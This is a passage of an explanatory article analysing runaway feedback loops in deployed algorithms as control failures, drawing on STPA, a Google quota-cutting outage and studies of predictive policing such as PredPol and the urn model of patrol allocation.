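# Runaway feedback loops in deployed algorithms, analyzed as control failures

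## What is a feedback loop, and when does it count as a control failure?

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes part of its input. A thermostat switches on a heater, which warms the room, and the room's temperature then determines whether the heater stays on. Many algorithms that companies and public bodies use to make decisions are also in feedback loops, because they learn from data that their own actions helped to produce. Crime-prediction software sends police to a district, and whatever they record there goes into the next prediction. A recommender system, which picks what someone sees next on a video or news site, learns from clicks on items that it selected. A lender's scoring model learns from the repayments of the people who got loans.

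A feedback loop is often harmless, or even useful. But a small error can also grow with each pass around the loop, or never go away. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a changing process within limits, has terms for these behaviours. Safety engineers have built on it to develop a method for working out why nobody corrected such errors.

### How a loop grows or shrinks an error

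A system is closed-loop if its output affects its later input, and open-loop otherwise. A toaster on a two-minute timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. The distinction is less obvious for software that learns. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that regular retraining does not by itself close a loop. Suppose a college predicts applicants' exam results and later adds every applicant's result to its data, admitted or not. The model changes over time, but the admission decisions don't affect which results it learns from, so no loop runs through the training data. There would be such a loop if different decisions had produced different data.

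A closed loop is either reinforcing, which means it enlarges a deviation, or balancing, which means it shrinks one. The older names, positive and negative feedback, confuse many people, who take them to mean "good" and "bad". For example, Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that calls a loop "negative" in which prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. In systems theory that loop is positive, because it reinforces itself.

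How fast a deviation grows or shrinks depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies it. If the gain is g and the deviation starts at e, then after n rounds it is gⁿ × e. After 20 rounds, a gain of 0.9 leaves 12% of the original deviation, while a gain of 1.1 makes it almost seven times as large. After one round, the deviations are 90% and 110% of their original size, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide.

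Even with a gain below 1, a loop can build up a large error if new error enters on every round. If a biased data source adds 1 unit of error per round to a loop with gain 0.9, the total error rises towards 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units. That is ten times what the source adds each round, although the loop doesn't run away because the error levels off.

Gain is measured per trip around the loop, so the speed of growth also depends on how long each trip takes. If the owner retrains a model every night, it makes 20 trips in under three weeks; if the owner retrains it yearly, the same sevenfold growth takes 20 years. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, separates three sources of delay within each trip: equipment that responds late to a command, a process that takes time to change, and sensors that take readings only at intervals. An employer that hires by algorithm may wait a year to learn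 whether a new hire worked out, and may make hundreds more hires in the meantime. A late reading describes a past state, so with enough delay even a balancing loop can overshoot and swing back and forth.

### Runaway, lock-in and hysteresis

Runaway is a deviation that keeps growing until it meets a limit. It needs a gain above 1, and there is always a limit because shares stop at 100% and budgets run out. For police patrols, the limit would be every patrol in one district. Pagan and colleagues note that such limits can stabilise a reinforcing loop. An auditor who arrives after the system has hit its limit will therefore see a steady state and may conclude that nothing is wrong. The same system can also reinforce deviations under some conditions and balance them under others.

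Lock-in is an error that persists without growing because nobody collects the data that would correct it. Suppose an employer's model wrongly rates the graduates of one college as poor hires. The employer hires none of them, so it never sees how they would have done. It then retrains the model only on the people it did hire, and the wrong rating remains. The error has a loop gain of exactly 1, so it stays the same size however many times the employer retrains the model. The employer probably won't notice, since the model's predictions about the people it hired may be very accurate.

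Hysteresis is an effect that remains after its cause has gone. The word comes from physics, where iron stays magnetic after the current that magnetised it stops. Voice assistants may be an example. Journalists found that early ones understood non-native speakers less well, and people who get poor service tend to leave. If the developer later improves the accuracy, those users do not automatically come back, and many will never hear about the fix.

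Runaway, lock-in and hysteresis are easy to confuse and can occur together, but they need different repairs. Stopping a runaway requires lowering the gain. Fixing lock-in requires collecting the missing data. The employer in the example could hire a few graduates of the neglected college and see how they do. Neither repair works for hysteresis, because the world itself has changed and the measurements may already be accurate. Someone has to undo the effect directly, for instance by winning back the users who left.

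### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues distinguish feedback loops by where a decision re-enters the system. They describe automated decisions as a chain of steps. A person comes forward from a population, and the software receives only measured features of that person's real traits. A model uses those features to predict an outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect the chain at five points, which account for every loop in the 24 papers on automated decision-making that the researchers reviewed.

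They also simulated each loop on an imaginary website with 1,000 users in two groups. The site uses past clicks to predict how likely each user is to be interested in one video, recommends the video if the likelihood is above one half, and retrains its model after every round.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | A college admits few people from one group, and fewer of them apply the next year | The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 |
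| Individual | The person's real traits | A reader's opinions move towards the articles that a site recommends | Interests split into a high camp and a low camp |
| Feature | The measured traits | A borrower's credit score rises after repayment | The site stopped underrating one group's interest |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
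| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills only of people it hired | Predictions became accurate quickly for one group and slowly for the other |

In the run with the feature loop, feedback removed a bias. The two groups were equally interested in the video, but the site's initial records put one group's interest 0.2 too low. New clicks kept correcting the records, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate was gone. Feedback loops in a learning system are therefore not always defects, because some of them correct the system's errors.

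The model loop came close to lock-in. The site kept recommending the video to the keener group, so it quickly gathered data on them and little on the others. Its predictions for the second group eventually became accurate, but only because noise in the click records put a few of that group's members above the threshold, which led the site to recommend the video to them by accident.

The simulation shows that loops can worsen, preserve or remove a bias, but not how often each happens on real websites. Some of the results also follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, interests split into two groups because the researchers assumed that a user's interest rises after each recommendation and falls without one. The classification itself is more reliable, since it depends only on which step of the chain a decision affects.

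The classification is still not always easy to apply, because a single lending decision could plausibly set off all five loops. People also respond to decisions deliberately, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. Applicants who know that a college looks at test scores might study the subject harder, which changes their real ability, or drill for the test, which changes only the score. Scores rise either way, so the college cannot tell from the scores alone whether to welcome the increase.

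### What control requires

A feedback loop counts as a control failure only if there is a controller, meaning a party that decides and acts, and a controlled process that it is supposed to keep within some limit. A reinforcing loop is not a failure in itself, since compound interest is a reinforcing loop that benefits savers.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller must meet. It must have a goal, such as a temperature to maintain (the goal condition). It must be able to affect the state of the process (the action condition). It must have, or be, a model of the process (the model condition). A thermostat's model can be as simple as the current temperature, the desired one and a rule about what heating does. Engineers call a person's model of the process a mental model. The controller must also be able to find out what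 state the process is in (the observability condition).

The employer with the faulty hiring model meets three of the four conditions. It has a goal of hiring people who will do the job well, it can act by hiring and rejecting applicants, and it has a model. But it cannot observe how the people it rejected would have performed, and that gap alone is enough to preserve the error indefinitely. A better or faster training algorithm would not help.

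A feedback loop counts as a control failure when someone has the task of keeping a process within a limit, and the process goes or stays outside that limit because one or more of the four conditions does not hold. Runaway is neither necessary nor sufficient, because an error that stays constant for ten years can be a control failure, while rapid growth that everyone wanted is not one.

### STAMP and STPA

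Leveson turned this way of thinking into a general model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. To prevent a repeat, they break the chain somewhere, perhaps with a thicker wall or a protective barrier. In STAMP, an accident is instead a case of inadequate control, in which nothing enforced a constraint the system needed to stay safe. Broken parts are only one way this can happen.

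The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the sensors in the footpads, which sent a brief signal. The vibration was within the sensors' design specification. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, again as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that the lander was still 40 metres above the ground. It hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour.

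No part failed in the sense of departing from its specification. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4*, adds that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running until there was an active indication of landing, and that the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on methods that look for failures. An assessor using such methods might conclude that all three touchdown sensors would have to break at once for the computer to detect a landing wrongly, put the odds at one in a billion, and look no further.

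Algorithms that learn can do harm without any malfunction. Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that reliability and safety are different properties and can even conflict. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is less safe in the mall. Similarly, a scoring model can run for years without a bug, retrain on schedule and pass every software test while the error in its data grows.

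STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP to a particular system before an accident happens. It has four steps. In the first, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in bad enough circumstances. In the second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The diagram can run from a machine at the bottom to a regulator at the top.

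In the third step, Leveson and Thomas take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. They distinguish four types of unsafe control action, which an aircraft's automatic brakes can illustrate. First, the system may fail to brake on landing. Second, it may brake when it should not, such as during take-off, or with the wrong force. Third, it may brake at the wrong moment, such as too long after touchdown. Fourth, it may brake for the wrong length of time, such as by letting go before the aircraft has slowed down. They hold that these four types are provably complete, though each has subtypes.

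The fourth step asks how an unsafe action, or a safe action that goes astray, could come about. There are again four kinds of causal scenario:

1. The controller has adequate information and acts unsafely anyway.
2. The feedback is wrong or absent, so that the controller acts unsafely on a false picture.
3. The controller sends a safe command, and it does not arrive or arrives garbled.
4. The command arrives intact, and the controlled process does not respond to it properly.

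The lander belongs under the second heading, since the touchdown signal arrived while the craft was in the air.

STPA is a worst-case method that identifies what could go wrong, but not how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure is not a runnable simulation. This limit is particularly important for feedback loops because an analyst can learn from STPA that a hiring model gets no feedback on rejected applicants, but not whether the resulting error has a gain of 0.9 or 1.1. Finding the gain requires writing down equations or measuring the loop in operation.

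### Google's quota incident

In 2021, an automatic system at Google caused a significant outage by cutting a critical internal service's computing resources to well below what the service was using. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google describe the case in an article for USENIX, an association for people who work on computing systems. The case is useful here because the system did what its designers had intended.

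Google gives many of its internal services a quota, a ceiling on the resources they may use. Unused quota is waste, so a program called the rightsizer compares each service's quota with its usage and lowers the quota if usage stays well below it. In STPA terms, the rightsizer is the controller, its control action is to reduce a quota, and its feedback is a figure for current usage. The loss to avoid is an outage. The hazard is a state in which a service is entitled to less than it needs. The unsafe control action is to cut a quota below what the service needs, which is an example of the second of the four types, an action that is unsafe to take in the circumstances.

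All four kinds of scenario could contribute here. The rightsizer could miscalculate or receive a wrong usage figure, its command could fail to reach the quota system, or the quota system could mishandle the command. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into making the calculation correct, but they had a weaker understanding of the usage figure, which came from several data collectors and complicated logic for adding up their results.

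In the incident, the usage figure was far too low, so the rightsizer's new quota, though correctly calculated from that figure, was far too small. Google had foreseen that a cut might sometimes be wrong, so the system held the cut for several weeks to give someone time to step in. But it notified nobody that a cut was pending. After those weeks, the system applied the cut and the service ran short of quota.

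There were two control loops, and the feedback failed in both. In the inner loop, the rightsizer controlled the quota using a false reading of usage. In the outer loop, Google's engineers were supposed to control the rightsizer. They had a goal and could act, because the waiting period was there to let them cancel a bad decision, but they could not observe that there was a decision to cancel. A delay protects a system only if someone notices the problem during it, and here the weeks of waiting only lengthened the time Google spent in a hazardous state without knowing it.

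In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus tells what appears to be the same story, with a waiting period of 30 days, except that there were indicators that the unsafe action was coming and no engineer was monitoring them. The remedy depends on which version is correct. Google needed to build a signal if none existed, but if one existed and nobody looked at it, Google needed to make somebody responsible for reading it, because another signal might have gone unread too.

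Google had an outage with very similar mechanics in December 2020, in the service that handles login credentials. The company's report, quoted in SecurityWeek, traces the outage to a migration that October. Engineers registered the service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and those parts reported the service's usage as 0. When a grace period expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. According to a passage of the report quoted in SiliconANGLE (2020), Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a service with zero reported load. Falzone and Treynor Sloss date their incident to 2021 and do not name the service, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event.

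A notice to the right engineer would have prevented the 2021 outage even with the bad usage figure in place. So would a rule against drastically cutting a critical service's quota without human approval. Leveson denies that accidents have root causes at all. Even if one rejects that view, an investigator who calls the bad figure the root cause and stops there will repair one data collector and leave the silent waiting period unchanged.

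Google now uses STPA to look for hazards in advance and a companion method, CAST, to study incidents afterwards. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many others. These reports come from people who developed or champion the method, and a count of scenarios doesn't measure how many would have become outages. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also don't claim that anyone had analysed the rightsizer before it caused trouble, and the right scenario is much easier to spot once the outcome is known. Adoption is another obstacle, since Holthaus reports that most people who attended Google's three-day workshop enjoyed it but then did not try the method on their own systems.

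Both articles report a finding from Google that software developers carefully design the path that sends commands out, but give much less thought to the path that brings information back. This finding does look solid, partly because it is so mundane.

### Four faults of a feedback channel

A controller's feedback channel is the path by which it receives information about the state of the process. *Engineering a Safer World* states the basic principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Leveson and Thomas list the ways feedback can fail, which can be regrouped into four categories. Feedback can be missing, distorted, delayed or ignored.

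Feedback is missing when the controller doesn't get information it needs, either because no channel exists or because nothing comes through it. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept pressing the brakes longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals would not have supplied the missing feedback. The employer that never sees how rejected applicants would have performed has the same problem, as does a lender with the applicants it refuses, but in these cases it is harder to fix.

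Distorted feedback reaches the controller but is misleading. The usage figure in the quota incident is a simple example. A sensor can also mislead while working correctly. If an aircraft's wheels lock on a wet runway, their speed is zero, and a computer that relies on wheel speed will register the aircraft as stopped. In a learning system, the controller's own actions may distort the feedback. Police records depend on where officers went as well as where crimes took place, and clicks depend on what a site displayed. More data of the same kind will not remove this distortion, because every new record contains it.

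Delayed feedback accurately describes an earlier state of the system. The controller may therefore correct a problem that no longer exists, or keep repeating a mistake whose consequences have not yet appeared. Until the feedback arrives, this fault is easy to mistake for missing feedback. Because delayed feedback does eventually arrive, a controller that can slow down, or make smaller changes in the meantime, can remedy the fault without a new source of data.

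Feedback is ignored when it is correct and arrives in time, but the controller does not act on it. The controller may misread it, have no procedure for dealing with it, or have reasons to prefer not to know. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA had data from earlier flights showing erosion of the O-rings, the seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers had also voiced concern about how the seals behaved in cold weather, but managers launched anyway. The accident also involved missing feedback. People had long known that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup, but nobody had entered this in the relevant NASA database, and those who decided to launch did not know it.

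## Why does crime prediction send police back to the same places, and does this happen in practice?

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crimes will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to assign patrols. What officers record on patrol goes into the next forecast, which makes this a model loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification. Critics fear that a department will keep returning to the districts it already patrols, find crime there because it is patrolling them, and take that crime as proof that the forecast was right.

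The best-known product is PredPol. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology. PredPol marks boxes of 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol on each shift, and it borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a box at time t is

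λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over the past crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over all later time, each recorded crime adds a total of θ expected crimes to the forecast. The formula has no term for how much time officers spent in the box, so a crime noticed by a passing patrol counts the same as one a resident phoned in. The statistician Kristian Lum told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the results barely differed from a moving average on the data she had examined.

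### The Oakland simulation

Testing whether such software goes wrong requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. For drug crime, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey in which people report whether they use drugs. They combined it with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, an artificial list of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city, to estimate the number of drug users in every grid square.

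Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011, and it flagged the places that the records already over-represented. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

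That result shows bias but no feedback loop, because the algorithm copied a pattern from the records without changing them. In a second run, Lum and Isaac closed the loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed in each square the algorithm flagged and feeding the extra crimes into the following days' forecasts. They assumed that officers who spend more time in a place find more crime there. The gap between the predicted rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing.

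So the algorithm does not correct for extra policing. Lum and Isaac assumed that extra policing uncovers 20% more crime, but they did not measure the increase.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that it learns from crime reports, not arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest. It added that the feedback result does not depend on the drug survey, because even perfectly representative records would become unrepresentative once extra patrols began to find extra crime. This argument is sound only for crimes that officers find by being there, since the owner of a burgled house calls the police whether or not a patrol car was nearby. As for whether PredPol forecasts drug crime, *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist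 listed drug crime among the crimes that the company could predict.

### An urn as a model of a police department

The Oakland simulation showed that the forecast drifted, but not where the drift would end. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) answered that question with a model simple enough to solve. The model separates discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for instance by calling 911. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the department sends its officers.

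The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. It represents the crime records as an urn of balls, with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets that day's patrol.

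Suppose for now that the records contain only discovered incidents. Let p be the true crime rate in A and q the rate in B, and let officers discover crime at exactly those rates. (This is generous to the software, as Ensign and colleagues point out.) The average number of balls added each day is then given by a replacement matrix:

| | Red balls added | Black balls added |
|---|---|---|
| Officer draws red and patrols A | p | 0 |
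| Officer draws black and patrols B | 0 | q |

The two zeros cause all the trouble. A day spent in A adds nothing to what the department knows about B.

If the two areas have equal crime rates and 70% of the balls are red, the officer spends 70% of days in A and makes 70% of the discoveries there, so the new balls are also 70% red on average. The loop gain is exactly 1, and the split has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the split settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

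A real department starts with far more than two records, which makes the outcome less random but no more correct. The two Oakland districts with the most drug incidents began with 609 and 379 records. That initial ratio would be locked in, so even if the two districts had equal crime, the first district's share of patrols would settle close to its starting share of 62%, and almost certainly between 57% and 66%.

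Now suppose the crime rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B. If patrols start evenly split, B produces about 11 new records for every 10 from A. That raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of new records again. If p and q are the crime rates in A and B, and x is the share of patrols going to A, then A's share of new records is px / (px + q(1 − x)). The split stays constant only where this equals x, which happens at 0 and at 1, and only 0 is stable when B has more crime. Ensign and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, all patrols end up in B, although the correct split between A and B would have been about 48 to 52.

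The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not the time needed to reach it, which can be very long. In an urn that keeps every ball, B's pile grows on average as the 1.1th power of A's pile. If the two piles start level, A's must grow about a thousandfold before B's is twice as large. No department will use the system for that long, so a difference as small as 10% against 11% would in practice look much more like lock-in than runaway.

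Discarding old records makes the split in patrols shift faster, because those records no longer slow the change. If each forecast used only the records from the previous round, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A would grow by a factor of 1.1 every round, reaching 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each round. They used Oakland's estimated rates of 3.69 drug incidents a day in one district and 2.82 in the other. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the district with the higher rate.

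### What residents' reports change

Most departments also log what residents tell them. Reports come in from both districts every day, including from the one the officer did not visit. Let w be the weight that the forecast gives to reported incidents and 1 − w the weight of discovered ones, and suppose that residents too report at the true rates. The matrix becomes:

| | Red balls added | Black balls added |
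|---|---|---|
| Officer patrols A | p | wq |
| Officer patrols B | wp | q |

The zeros have gone. The split now comes to rest where A's share of all new records equals its share of patrols, x, and rearranging that condition gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − w)(q − p)x² + [(1 − w)(p − q) − w(p + q)]x + wp = 0

The left side measures how far A's new records exceed the number that would keep its share at x. A's share rises when the left side is positive and falls when it is negative. A stable resting point is therefore a root where the left side has a negative derivative.

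With the Oakland rates and equal weights (w = 0.5), the equation is −0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0. Its roots are about 0.599 and −7.08, and the derivative is negative at the first. So about 60% of patrols go to the first district, when the correct share is 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%. (The general solution that Ensign and colleagues print takes the other root, which is right only when the second district has more crime.)

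The error stays small because the loop gain is only about 0.32. If patrols started out split correctly, the new records would put the first district at 58.9%, which is 2.2 percentage points too high. Each pass through the loop multiplies such an error by the gain, so the total levels off at 2.2 / (1 − 0.32), or about 3.2 points. Without the reports, the district's share could keep rising to 100%.

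Solving the equation for other weights shows how much depends on the mix of records:

| Weight on reported incidents | Long-run share of patrols sent to the first district |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 56.7% (correct) |

An independent source of information thus reduces a runaway loop to a modest bias, if it gets substantial weight. A department that forecasts burglary, which victims usually report, is near the bottom of the table. One that forecasts drug possession or public drinking is near the top, because hardly anyone reports these and officers find them by looking. The choice of input data may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. Isaac quotes an account of police in Kent, England, who included nuisance crimes when they tried out PredPol in 2013 and found that it predicted those crimes best.

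The reports also have to be independent of the patrols, and this is only roughly true. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which a 10% rise in police officers per head went with only a 1.5% rise in the rate at which households reported thefts. Police had a larger effect on reporting in Milwaukee, where residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls than expected after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. If aggressive patrols also make residents stop calling, the reports that were supposed to stabilize the first feedback loop create a second one.

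### Repairing the loop by throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour.

Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. A discovery in A enters the records only if the second draw is black, which happens 10% of the time, while a discovery in B enters 90% of the time. The average number of new records per day is 0.9 × 0.1 × p for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × q for B. Both are multiplied by 0.09, so new records arrive in the ratio p to q, and this ratio is the same for any split of patrols. When police visit a district more often, the department discards a larger share of its discoveries, which exactly cancels the effect of the extra visits. Survey statisticians get a similar result by giving over-sampled groups less weight.

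In simulation, the repaired urn settled at the correct shares, even in the hardest comparison, between the Oakland district with 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen one with 7. Estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first district as in the second, so the first district's correct share was 61%.

The researchers also tested the repair on PredPol's own algorithm, which needed no change because the repair filters the incoming data. They ran the algorithm 300 times for a simulated year, training it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct value but were still very noisy. The unfiltered results were less regular than the urn's steady rise to 100%, perhaps because a year is short and the forecasts were already noisy.

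The repair discards most of the data when patrols are uneven. If patrols are split 90 to 10 and crime rates are equal, the department keeps only 18% of its discoveries, and at 99 to 1 it keeps about 2%. If every patrol goes to A, there are no records from B and the method stops working.

The repair also rests on assumptions that a real department might not meet. The department has to choose districts at random, with known probabilities, but PredPol's customers sent officers to the highest-ranked boxes, which left the other boxes with no chance of a visit. Somebody must correctly label each incident as discovered or reported. Officers must also be equally good at finding crime, and equally keen to record it, in every district. If A and B have the same amount of crime but officers in A record twice as much of what they see, the repaired urn will estimate that A has twice as much crime. Ensign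 and colleagues accept that their solutions may fail when discovered and reported incidents do not track true crime.

The model itself includes two further assumptions: that patrols should be allocated in proportion to each district's share of crime, which is open to dispute, and that patrols do not affect crime. If patrols deter crime, sending more of them to a district leaves fewer crimes there to record, and this balancing effect lowers the loop gain.

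### Evidence from working departments

The loop can exist outside a simulation only if forecasts change where officers go, officers then create records that would not otherwise have existed, and those records change later forecasts. The field evidence concerns the first two steps, mostly the second, and no study here follows all three over time in one department.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the only randomised trial to look for bias, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department from November 2011 to January 2013. Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and Mohler has been its chief data scientist. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random each day, picked the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The target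 crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and nor did total arrests in each division. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analyst | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
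|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling in arrests to the algorithm's more accurate predictions, since its boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. That probably explains most of it. But dividing arrests by recorded crimes could miss feedback, because if patrols increased both, the ratio would hide the increase.

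The trial found no loop and no added racial bias, but its design could not have detected a loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so any slow drift in the records would have affected both and cancelled out in the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues also state that they tested whether the algorithm made arrests more biased than an analyst did, not whether arrests were already biased. They say pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over, which the urn model also implies.

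Isaac reanalysed the arrests inside the boxes per resident of each racial group and found a statistically significant increase only for Black residents. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because dividing two counts by the same population cannot change the ratio between them, and the test apparently treated arrests per 100,000 residents as numbers of arrests. In Foothill the whole increase is from 2 arrests to 9. The Southwest figures deserve more attention, since arrests in the boxes rose from 71 to 158 for Black people and from 25 to 44 for Latinos, and stayed at 6 for white people. However, the original test did not find a significant racial difference in the three divisions taken together.

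Isaac also compared arrest rates before and after police began using PredPol, and reports that they rose most sharply in the neighbourhoods that already had the most recorded crime. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would a decision by commanders to crack down on those neighbourhoods. We can't distinguish the two explanations without comparable districts that never used PredPol.

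The Markup obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, made between 2018 and 2021, and compared them with census data. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. This is good evidence of a disparity in who would be patrolled, but not of a feedback loop, because neighbourhoods also differ in how much crime they have, and a forecast can reproduce an existing pattern without strengthening it.

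On the second link, The Markup found evidence against a strong loop. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that day. If predictions lead to no extra arrests, they add no extra arrest records to feed back into the algorithm. This is compatible with the doubling in Los Angeles, which came from comparing the algorithm's boxes with an analyst's different boxes, whereas The Markup compared the same areas on different days. But arrests are only part of what officers record, and officers may have ignored the predictions, since hardly any department would disclose whether they had acted on them.

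The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined forecasts for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% matched a reported crime. Wired's version of the story, *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), puts the number of forecasts at 23,631, made between February and December 2018. In a strong feedback loop, officers go where the software predicts crime and record crime there, which makes the forecasts come true and the software look more accurate than it is. The low match rate suggests that this did not happen in Plainfield.

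### Simulations built on city data

Because field data are scarce, researchers have run simulations with real city data. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied victim reports, which Brantingham and colleagues consider the safer source of data. They modelled a city on survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, where people in some districts report crime much less often than in others. Forecasts trained on the reports moved hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts with high or medium crime and high reporting. The simulation has no patrols that create new records, so it shows bias but not a feedback loop. This bias also means that the urn model's 56.7%, which a department reaches by relying on reports alone, is correct only if residents everywhere are equally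 willing to report crime.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) included patrols in its simulation of Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018. The study used 207,447 crime records from 2019 to 2022 to simulate 300 days of policing under eight settings. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so one officer would detect half of the crimes and five officers would detect 97%. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The next day's forecasts used only the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported.

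Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing, which maps where past crimes were densest and sends officers there. Both concentrated patrols over time. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and the fairest on most measures. But it also made the distribution of police across neighbourhoods more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for hot spots maps based on the last month of crime and three for maps based on a longer history. This fits the urn model, in which a long memory slows the concentration of patrols.

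When PredPol's method used records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The feedback loop sends more patrols to whichever neighbourhoods already have more recorded crime. Which group is harmed therefore depends on the city and the type of crime, and cannot be determined from the algorithm alone.

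Semsar and colleagues observed a feedback loop in a simulation they had built. They assumed that the city's database held every crime and that all neighbourhoods had the same reporting rate, and they ignored deterrence. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights also simulated a policing feedback loop in its 2022 report *Bias in Algorithms*. Both simulations show what can happen under stated assumptions, but neither is an observation of a real police force.

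The most useful result from Baltimore may be that the older method had the same problem. The loop arises when police send patrols to places where crime has been recorded and then record more crime there, which can also happen when a sergeant uses a pin map. Software makes this process faster and more regular, and perhaps makes people more reluctant to question it.

### What would show a loop in a real department

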